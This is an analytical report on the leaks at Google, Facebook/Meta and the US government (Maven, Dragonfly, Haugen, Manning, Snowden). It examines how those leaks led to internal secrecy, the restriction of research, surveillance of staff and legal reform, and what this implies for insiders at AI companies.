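In *AI at Google: our principles*, published on 7 June 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for anything else whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) was right to call the pledge vague, since Google had always described Maven as non-offensive and could have argued that the new rules allowed it.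 But the pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

### Dragonfly

The public learned of Dragonfly on 1 August 2018 from The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018). Google had been working on the project since spring 2017 and had built an Android app that would remove websites blocked in China, including the BBC and Wikipedia, from the first page of results. For some sensitive queries, it would show no results. The app was six to nine months from a possible launch, pending approval from Beijing.

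The Intercept's source said that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about the project. The source objected to companies and governments "collaborating in the oppression of their people" and feared that China's system would become a template for other countries.

This leak had more effect than the one about Maven, because hardly anyone at Google could have protested without it. About 1,400 employees soon signed a letter asking for more say over the ethics of their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, spent about a month asking for answers inside the company and resigned at the end of August. He argued that Dragonfly violated Google's AI principles, which ruled out technologies contrary to human rights. Google had published the principles less than three months earlier as a concession to staff, who were already using them to press for another. In September Poulson wrote to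 US senators about the project, and AIWI says his campaigning helped end it.

Vice President Mike Pence also called on Google to drop Dragonfly in October, and members of Congress questioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about it in December. Four people told The Intercept that Google executives had shut some of the company's privacy and security staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline a review of the human rights risks. One of the four, Yonatan Zunger, had worked on the project and gave his name.

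In December 2018 The Intercept reported that Dragonfly's engineers had lost access to data they relied on because the privacy team objected, and that work had largely stopped. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project. Nobody outside Google can say whether the petition, the politicians or the privacy team led the company to end it, but all of them acted on information that the leak had made public. As far as is publicly known, Google has not revived the project.

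### What Google closed off

Google had been unusually open with its staff. Employees could read many internal documents and question the founders at a weekly all-staff meeting known as TGIF. Executives discussed Dragonfly at the meeting on 16 August 2018, but stopped early after staff noticed that a New York Times reporter was tweeting the executives' remarks live.

Google imposed more lasting restrictions in 2019. In May its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, reminded employees that they could be fired for opening documents marked "need to know" without authorisation. In November Pichai cut the all-staff meeting to once a month and confined it to products and business strategy. He told staff that "a coordinated effort" was under way to share what executives said at the meetings with outsiders, and that only about a quarter of employees still watched.

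Pichai himself linked the cut in meetings to leaks, so it is the harm that can most safely be traced to them. But the leakers had very different aims. In September 2018 the right-wing news site Breitbart published a recording of a 2016 meeting at which Google's leaders lamented Donald Trump's election. The person who leaked it was almost certainly not trying to stop military AI. Opponents of Maven and Dragonfly therefore share responsibility for the restrictions with people who thought Google was too left-wing and others who simply passed on gossip.

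On 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four employees, several of whom had been active in protests. In a memo to staff, it accused them of "clear and repeated violations" of data security rules, by searching for and sharing documents unrelated to their jobs. The four said Google was punishing them for organising. In December Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up to tell colleagues about their right to organise.

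In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise at work, issued a complaint against Google. It alleged that the company had unlawfully spied on and questioned employees, and had unlawfully dismissed Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland. Berland had looked at colleagues' calendars while protesting against Google's use of a consultancy known for opposing unions. A complaint is not a ruling, and Google maintained that it had acted lawfully.

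These dismissals are weaker evidence of backlash against leaks than they first appear. Much of the dispute concerned union organising, and Google objected to what the employees had looked up inside the company as well as to what they had passed on. Lawful protest was safer than leaking, but it still carried risks. In April 2019 two employees accused Google of retaliating against them for organising efforts that included a walkout by some 20,000 staff over sexual harassment (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). *Google deepmind union bid ai military israel* reports that Google fired more than 50 people in 2024 after a protest over its military work.

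### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the accompanying blog post (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). The post's argument was that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. That July, the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

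The pledge therefore lasted about six years and eight months, but it had already proved narrower than many staff hoped. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects were available to Israel's defence ministry. Google has said the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military uses.

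Google could withdraw the promise its staff had won without anyone else's agreement, and it did so once military work had become respectable among its competitors. A company cannot repeal a law such as SB 53 on its own, which gives insiders a reason to seek legislation even when an employer would make a concession sooner.

### The Pentagon deal of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One expert read the agreement as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a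 lawful use the government wants.

News of the talks leaked before Google signed. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of staff had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse. Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. By contrast, staff in 2018 forced Google to give up Maven, even though they only found out about it months after the contract began.

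Some staff tried to persuade executives privately. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts and took his case to senior colleagues, but nobody evaluated his proposal. He had some reason to hope, because Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, had written that February that mass surveillance violates the US constitution, according to Firstpost.

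In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's UK offices voted to seek recognition. They wanted the old weapons pledge back, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds (Beatrice Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). A director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, formally resigned on 20 October.

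Liguori's resignation led to Google's one clear concession of the year, on speech rather than weapons. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for life, much as OpenAI's exit agreements had once done to its former staff. After she and another researcher left, UK colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Google dropped the restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving, as Breese reports. This protects staff less than a new contract would, since a later executive could change the policy. Still, they won it through public resignation and open complaint, without leaking technical secrets or damaging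 any work.

### Did secrecy weaken the later protests?

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, and that "it is harder to organize internally now". The Maven protest began on an internal mailing list. A DeepMind researcher said in 2026 that some colleagues had not heard of the letter against the Pentagon deal because the company had said nothing about the contract internally. Liguori told Breese that when she posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels, moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language.

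The number of signatures also fell, from 4,000 in 2018 to around 1,000 on the 2026 letter. Google's workforce had roughly doubled in that time, so the share of staff who signed fell from about one in 22 to fewer than one in 150.

But Google had other reasons for some of these changes. For instance, the social network may have been the workplace version of Google+, which Google also withdrew from its customers. Information also kept leaking. In July 2019, after Walker's warning, employees who feared reprisal anonymously gave The Intercept internal emails about Google-backed startups, one of which analysed drone footage for the Army. Documents about the Nimbus contract leaked in 2025, and news of the Pentagon deal leaked in 2026. Journalists could also get information without insiders. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with Google and other AI companies, and *AI Giants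 Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes what it obtained.

Staff also kept the ability to organise. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, some 5 percent of the division, signed a letter against military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. The letter did not end the contracts. About the same share of staff across Google had signed the Maven petition.

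Changes in bargaining power explain this better than secrecy does. Layoffs have made engineers easier to replace, and managers hope AI will replace more of them. In 2018 Google could withdraw from Maven without losing much. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing them.

OpenAI had also tightened its internal secrecy and signed a Pentagon deal in 2026. Staff dissent coincided with a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Internal secrecy evidently doesn't prevent a successful protest when customers join. At Google, secrecy probably kept some people from signing the letter, but to change the outcome, a few thousand more signatures would have had to outweigh the company's risk of being treated like Anthropic.

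## The Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen

After its leaks, Google mainly restricted what employees could learn about one another's projects. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, also restricted its own research into whether its products hurt people. Its experience is therefore directly relevant to the fear that a leak from an AI company would damage safety work.

Facebook was once about as open with its staff as Google. According to The Verge Today (2021), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg regularly shared sensitive information with every employee at a weekly meeting until around 2016, and the information rarely leaked. One former employee was amazed that he could read detailed plans for unannounced products he had no part in.

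### What Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on curbing election misinformation, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what companies tell investors. The Journal began publishing articles about them that September, and Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October.

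The documents about teenagers had the longest-lasting effects. In one internal survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they already disliked how they looked, Instagram made them unhappier. According to *2021 Facebook leak*, company researchers also found that some boys were hurt by comparing themselves with others on Instagram. These findings were based on teenagers' own impressions, so they cannot establish how much harm Instagram caused. Facebook published some of the research on 29 September and said that press reports had mischaracterised it.

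The leak also exposed an evasive answer to Congress. In August 2021 senators had asked Facebook whether its research had found that its platforms could harm children's mental health. The company replied that it was "not aware of a consensus" on how much screen time was too much, according to a later letter from Senator Blumenthal's office. The senators needed the leaked documents to learn how much that reply left out.

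US law protects employees who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, and the agency's rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. Haugen's complaints therefore argued that Facebook had misled investors about problems it knew about. This protection did not cover giving documents to a newspaper, so her disclosure was both whistleblowing and a leak. As far as is publicly known, Facebook never sued her.

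Haugen is a reasonable match for a safety-motivated insider. Much of her criticism concerned the algorithms that choose what Facebook's users see, which are a form of AI, and she wanted to make them less harmful. However, she was not worried about AI escaping human control.

### Hearings and new laws

Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had to testify that December. In February 2022 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products to reduce harm to children. The Senate later passed it by 91 votes to 3. It had not become law by the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*.

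Haugen's supporters also credit her with shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which make large platforms assess and reduce risks to their users. Both laws were in progress before the Journal published its first article. The European Commission had proposed its law nine months earlier, in December 2020, and the proposal required very large platforms to assess their risks, undergo audits and share data with approved researchers. The British government set out its plans in a white paper in April 2019 and published a draft bill in May 2021, the month Haugen left Facebook.

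Legislators were still amending both texts when she testified in London and Brussels that autumn. She may have helped to toughen them, or made it harder for lobbyists to weaken them. Establishing that would require finding a clause that changed after she testified and a drafter who attributes the change to her.

Internal documents are still as necessary as they were before the EU law. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, compared what Meta and TikTok disclosed under the law with internal documents that came out in American lawsuits. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and the data they held.

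### The lawsuits

The leak had more effect in American courts than in any legislature. After the Journal's reports, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general investigated Meta, and 29 states sued it in 2023. In August 2026, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That is roughly the company's average monthly revenue in 2025. Meta also agreed to cap the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, to stop sending them push notifications during school hours and to check users' ages more reliably.

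New Mexico sued Meta separately. In March 2026 a jury there found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and imposed a $375 million penalty, PBS reported. In August the judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million to help remedy the harm (Gil, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The day after the New Mexico jury's verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

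*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) combines the states' settlement with a $25 billion penalty over Cambridge Analytica. That penalty doesn't belong in this account because the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal broke years before Haugen's leak.

Haugen's documents helped to start these cases, but they were probably not the main evidence. Hughes (2026), in *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying*, traces the New Mexico trial back to the leak, but reports that more than a month into the year's proceedings jurors were asking whether they would see the leaked documents. Lawyers can force a company to hand over its records once a lawsuit is under way, and jurors in both March trials saw executives' emails and staff studies. Former employees also testified. The leak gave investigators a reason to look and a good idea of what to ask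 for. Meta's managers began reconsidering their research within a day of the leak, whereas the largest settlement took almost five years.

### What Zuckerberg and his colleagues considered

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Journal's article on teenage girls, Zuckerberg told senior executives by email that recent events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the exchange for his lawsuit, and it became public in early 2026. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge, describes the emails in detail.

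Zuckerberg thought Facebook was suffering for studying its own problems. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He accused YouTube of ignoring its problems to avoid attention. Facebook reported more child abuse material than its peers, which he thought made it look as if Facebook had more of it. He felt that the company deserved praise for its research, and that the media used the findings to accuse it of not doing enough.

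The comparison was partly unfair. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out that Apple does not run a social network, so it has less to study. YouTube and Snap have also published some safety work.

At least two executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, wrote that leaks "suck" and would keep happening, but that trying to understand these problems was "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting the research to problems that had some clear correlation with the use of Facebook's products. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed and added that the work was necessary to make a good product.

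A few days later Guy Rosen, who led work on platform safety, set out a range of options. The mildest was to bring the teams that studied highly sensitive topics together, so that the company could control access to their work. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when it needed a study. The executives recommended the mildest option. They planned to announce it shortly after Mosseri's testimony to the Senate, but Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and make him look as though he had been hiding something, so Meta announced the change before he testified.

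These emails are unusually good evidence that the leak led executives to restrict who could see research, because they were writing privately, within days of the leak, and gave a reason that now embarrasses the company. Nothing in the reported exchange amounts to an order to change findings or delete data. The evidence for that comes from the researchers.

### What the researchers described

On 8 September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers made a disclosure to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. Whistleblower Aid (2025), a legal group that represented them, said Meta had repeatedly deleted or doctored research showing harm to children. Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Sattizahn had worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, and Savage had led research on young users of its virtual reality headsets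 until 2023.

The Washington Post reported that about six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta introduced new rules for research on sensitive topics. In an internal document, the company said it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing such research. According to a letter to Zuckerberg that Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published, a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review for studies of subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

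Lawyers did much of the reviewing. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to senators, Sattizahn recalled lawyers telling him that whole studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. He wrote that they decided how he could analyse results and which colleagues could see them, and that, with rare exceptions, they edited the results of every report he published after the leak. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* gives a similar account, in which lawyers rejected topics, rewrote survey questions and removed information from finished reports.

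The leak probably affected what Meta knew more than what it wrote down. Meta did not allow Savage to study what kinds of harm children experienced in VR, or how many users were underage. When the company was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, its lawyers never let her do research with children under 13. The senators' letter describes a rule that barred researchers from asking teenagers anything that might lead them to mention dieting or body image, the same subjects on which Haugen's documents had embarrassed the company.

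Savage also proposed Project Horton, a study of users' real ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and then the company cancelled it without telling her why. Savage told the subcommittee that accurate ages would have forced Meta to close a great many accounts, according to the transcript in Rev's *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*.

In another study, in Germany, a teenager said that strangers in VR had made sexual advances to his younger brother, who was under 10. The researchers say Meta made them delete the record.

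Sattizahn testified that Meta also split research into closed-off areas, so he could no longer take safety data to a team that needed it. Some researchers came to fear for their jobs. According to Senator Chuck Grassley, Sattizahn raised concerns about children's privacy with his managers in October 2023, and Meta fired him six months later. Grassley described the firing as alleged retaliation.

### Meta's reply

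Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Post that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative. The company said it had never banned all research on children under 13 and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. It denied that lawyers edited results or had the power to reject studies, and said research leaders made those decisions. It said the new rules were meant to make research accurate and useful. As for Germany, it said privacy laws required it to delete data about young children that it had collected without a parent's verified consent.

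Savage and Sattizahn answered most of this. They had never alleged a total ban. Approved studies are not always carried out, as Project Horton showed, and the whistleblowers themselves had done many of the 180 studies. They argued that the privacy laws did not apply in Germany because the researchers were interviewing the boy's mother, who had consented, and had collected nothing that identified him.

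Meta may have had a reasonable argument on that last point, since a cautious lawyer could well order a deletion that the law did not strictly require. The researchers are more believable on the lawyers' role, because they gave sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents, and two people from overlapping teams described the same practices. However, few outsiders have been able to check all the documents, and all six were unhappy with how Meta had treated their work.

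### How much the leak changed

Savage testified that managers told researchers the restrictions were meant to protect them from being part of any future leak. Her testimony, Zuckerberg's email and the timing make it very likely that the leak caused Meta to tighten control of its research. Sattizahn described the restrictions as still in place in 2024, more than two years after they began.

But Meta shelved at least one unwelcome study before Haugen's leak, so the leak can't explain that decision. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which tested what happened when people gave up Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project, according to court filings that The American Bazaar describes.

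Meta also had legal reasons not to learn its users' ages. Under American privacy law, a company that knows it has users under 13 must get parental consent before collecting their personal data, or remove them. Meta's lawyers reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" when they turned studies down, and they might have turned them down even without Haugen's leak. But the leak seems to have turned occasional suppression of research into a routine that covered whole subjects.

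### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company that studies whether its products cause harm may learn how to improve them, but if the findings get out, critics and courts can use them as evidence that it knew about the harm. The expected loss is the chance of finding harm, multiplied by the chance that the finding gets out, multiplied by the resulting damage to the company.

Suppose a study would be worth $1 million to a company, has an even chance of finding serious harm, and would lead to a scandal costing $100 million if that finding leaked. If managers think 1 percent of such findings leak, the expected loss is $500,000 and the study is worth doing. After a big leak, they might raise their estimate to 10 percent, which brings the expected loss to $5 million. A manager who cares only about money would then cancel the study.

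The company can also reduce the loss by letting fewer people see the findings, wording them vaguely or avoiding the questions most likely to produce bad news. The researchers described Meta doing all three. In each case, the first studies to be compromised are those most likely to find harm, which the public needs most.

Courts can also demand a company's internal findings, so even a company with no leakers would have to worry about lawsuits. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, argues that the verdicts of March 2026 showed how research a company once funded to look responsible can become a liability. Haugen added to companies' worries about both leaks and lawsuits, since her documents helped bring the lawsuits about.

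The calculation also leaves out the consequences of not doing the research. A company that doesn't look for harm keeps causing it, and may have to pay more later. Ginsberg made a version of this point when he argued that research makes for a better product, and it helps explain why Meta did not abolish the teams.

### The restrictions produced new whistleblowers

Meta's restrictions on research were meant to prevent another damaging disclosure, but they led to one. Four years after Haugen leaked the company's internal findings, its researchers disclosed what Meta had stopped them from finding out. At least one of the six still worked there when Savage wrote her answers, so the restrictions had not prevented disclosures by current employees either. A week after the hearing, ten senators began examining the rules themselves, demanding every research proposal concerning minors submitted under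 the Social Issues Protocol, along with the reasons for any rejection.

This only limits the backlash, because a new whistleblower can reveal that nobody collected the data but can't supply it. Savage told senators that she could not say what percentage of children were harmed in VR, because Meta had not let her find out. She had to rely on her own observations, families' accounts and public reviews of Meta's apps. She also feared that her testimony would put her former colleagues and their field at risk, as Haugen's disclosure had.

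### Safety testing at AI companies

AI companies have less freedom than Meta to stop studying the risks of their products. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Leading companies also usually publish safety results with each major release, so one that stopped would attract attention. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, whereas only Meta could survey its users with full access to its data.

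These duties leave companies plenty of room to avoid bad news. The laws focus on disasters, but much of the research that could embarrass an AI company concerns ordinary harms, such as whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Only the company has its users' conversations, and few outsiders see a model before release. Even where testing is compulsory, staff can run the tests and skip the follow-up that would show how bad a problem is. The gap between what platforms report under the EU's Digital Services Act and what they know internally suggests this is a realistic worry. Insiders have already accused OpenAI of holding back research on economic harms.

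AI companies may also have more to lose from a bad finding than Meta did. For decades a law known as Section 230 protected online platforms from lawsuits over what their users posted. Olson reports that, according to legal experts, the law does not cover AI because models create their own content, and the records of companies' warnings and tests will shape how judges and juries rule. That gives a company a reason to keep fewer records, but also a reason to test properly, since a court could treat a failure to test as negligence.

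The effect of a leak therefore depends heavily on what the insider discloses. If she leaks a worrying result from a study the company chose to do, managers may conclude that they should not have done the study. If she shows that the company skipped a test it had promised or was legally required to do, they learn that skipping tests also harms the company. Haugen's leak was mostly of the first kind and the 2025 disclosure mostly of the second. An insider who wants more safety research has reason to prefer the second kind, and she may not have to leak at all, because SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities.

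## Staff surveillance and legal reform after the Manning and Snowden leaks

Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013 passed classified US documents to outsiders. The government reacted by watching its own staff much more closely, but Snowden's leak also led Congress and the courts to stop the mass collection of Americans' phone records. Neither leak involved AI, but they are worth studying because official documents record what followed in far more detail than technology companies usually give about their own leaks. A company can dismiss or sue an employee who leaks, while the US government can also send its leakers to prison.

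### What Manning and Snowden disclosed

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who said she wanted to start a public debate about the wars. She gave WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. BuzzFeed reported that the files included details of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan that the government had not disclosed. In 2013 a military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most other charges and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence, and she left prison in 2017.

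Snowden worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He gave journalists a large collection of top-secret documents because he thought the public should decide whether it wanted such extensive surveillance. The first story, in June 2013, revealed a secret court order requiring part of the phone company Verizon to hand over all its customers' call records daily. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

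### Monitoring the government's own staff

In January 2011 the White House budget office sent agencies an 11-page list of security questions for what it called the "post-WikiLeaks environment", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tightening Security in the “Post-WikiLeaks” Era*. The list suggested measuring employees' "despondence and grumpiness as a means to gauge waning trustworthiness", which the watchdog group POGO complained about in *OMB's Confusing Reply to Concerns*. The list also suggested that agencies might require staff to report any contact with the media. The budget director replied that the list imposed nothing new.

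On 7 October 2011 Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that uses classified computer networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. In November 2012 he issued a policy with minimum standards for these programmes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reprint both. Agencies must be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks. Their insider threat staff can also draw on personnel and disciplinary files, payroll records, polygraph reports, foreign travel records, financial disclosures and print logs. Everyone with a security clearance must sign an agreement accepting that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not, and use the results against them. They must also take yearly training in how to recognise and report a suspicious colleague.

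The policy's definition of an insider threat covers espionage, terrorism and unauthorised disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* pointed out that agencies could now use their counterintelligence and counterterrorism specialists against suspected leakers. The government published the policy only after reporters had obtained it.

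*Obama's crackdown views leaks as aiding enemies of U.S.* (Taylor and Landay, 2013) describes how agencies applied the rules. A Department of Education training manual listed "stress, divorce, financial problems" or frustration with co-workers as things that might turn a trusted colleague into a threat. A Defense Department strategy equated leaking with helping the country's enemies and instructed managers to "hammer this fact home". Staff who failed to report suspicions could face penalties, including criminal charges, and the Army wanted leaks reported even when the information was unclassified. The programme also covered agencies with little connection to national security, such as the Peace Corps and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (Reason, 2014).

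Watching colleagues for unhappiness probably doesn't catch many leakers. *Linchpin for Obama's plan to predict future leakers unproven* (Landay and Taylor, 2013) cites experts who said nobody had shown the profiling techniques to work. Nearly 5 million people had access to classified material at the time, and divorce and debt were far more common among them than leaking. The programme also failed to stop Snowden, though it was new then and many agencies were slow to set it up. Many agencies still had not met the 2012 minimum standards in 2018, when the task force in charge of the programme drew up a more advanced framework.

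### Tighter rules at the NSA

Snowden had been one of about 1,000 system administrators who ran the NSA's networks. In August 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it was cutting their number by about 90 percent, according to The Fiscal Times, and would automate much of their work. He had also introduced a rule that an administrator could access or move important information only with a second administrator present. Schneier reports in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that Alexander warned the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

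Alexander's announcements do not reliably show what the NSA achieved. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems.

The government also replaced periodic checks on clearance holders, most of whom it had reinvestigated every five or ten years, with continuous vetting. Computers now search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials when something turns up. The Federation of American Scientists described an early version as one part of the insider threat programme. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled in continuous vetting everyone who held a clearance through the department, about 3.6 million people.

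### Did staff become afraid to complain?

The executive order formally bars the insider threat programme from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. In 2012, Obama also ordered better protection for intelligence staff who complain through official channels, and one employment lawyer told Taylor and Landay that the administration was "a friend to whistle-blowers".

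Monitoring everything an employee does makes it hard to keep her complaints private. The minimum standards require agencies to set up a procedure for insider threat staff to request information held by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs a whistleblower would normally go to. A Pentagon official told Taylor and Landay that the law forbids retaliation against whistleblowers but "that doesn't mean you can't profile them before they're retaliated against".

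In 2014 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies wrote to Congress that the CIA's routine security monitoring of government computers had picked up emails between his office and congressional staff about whistleblower complaints. He warned of a chilling effect. His letters became public only in 2018, after Senator Chuck Grassley had pressed for years to have them declassified.

This is good evidence that monitoring can expose a lawful complaint, but much weaker evidence that people complained less as a result. Showing that would require comparing the number of complaints before and after 2011. The best-known individual cases don't show it either, because they began before the order. Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA officer, said the agency treated her as a security risk after she reported mismanagement internally. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, spent years trying to alert his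 superiors and Congress to waste, then went to a journalist. Prosecutors indicted him in 2010 and later dropped the serious charges. If fear of retaliation was common at these agencies, it was already common before Manning's leak affected policy.

### The end of bulk phone records

The phone records programme collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. NSA analysts could start from a suspicious number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that all phone records were relevant because any of them might later prove useful. A secret court had accepted this argument since 2006.

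Before Snowden's leaks, critics of government surveillance could hardly get a hearing in an ordinary court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. Four months later, the leaked Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the proof it needed to sue over the collection of phone records under a different law.

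In December 2013 one federal judge ruled that the programme was probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later another upheld it. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised collection on this scale, but did not decide whether the programme violated the constitution. Another appeals court agreed in 2020 that the programme had been illegal.

Less than four weeks after the New York ruling, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. It prohibited bulk collection under Section 215 and required the government to name a "specific selection term", such as a phone number, for each request. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask for those linked to an approved target. Still, in 2018 the NSA obtained more than 434 million call records from orders that covered only 11 targets. It gave up the replacement programme in 2019, and the legal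 authority for it expired in March 2020, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

The country probably lost little security when Congress ended the bulk programme. In January 2014 a federal oversight board said it could not find a single case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. That makes the reform easier to defend, but it also means Congress took away a power the NSA could easily do without.

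### The powers that survived

Congress was more reluctant to limit Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the agencies valued. The section let them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Although many of Snowden's documents concerned surveillance under it, Congress renewed the section in 2018 and again in 2024, when it also allowed the collection of intelligence about drug trafficking. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

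The same databases hold foreigners' messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers largely to tighter controls and to staff caution about rules Congress adopted in 2024. Snowden's role is indirect. The government began publishing surveillance statistics in June 2014, a year after his leak, and the 2015 law made many of them compulsory, which gave critics figures to use in their arguments.

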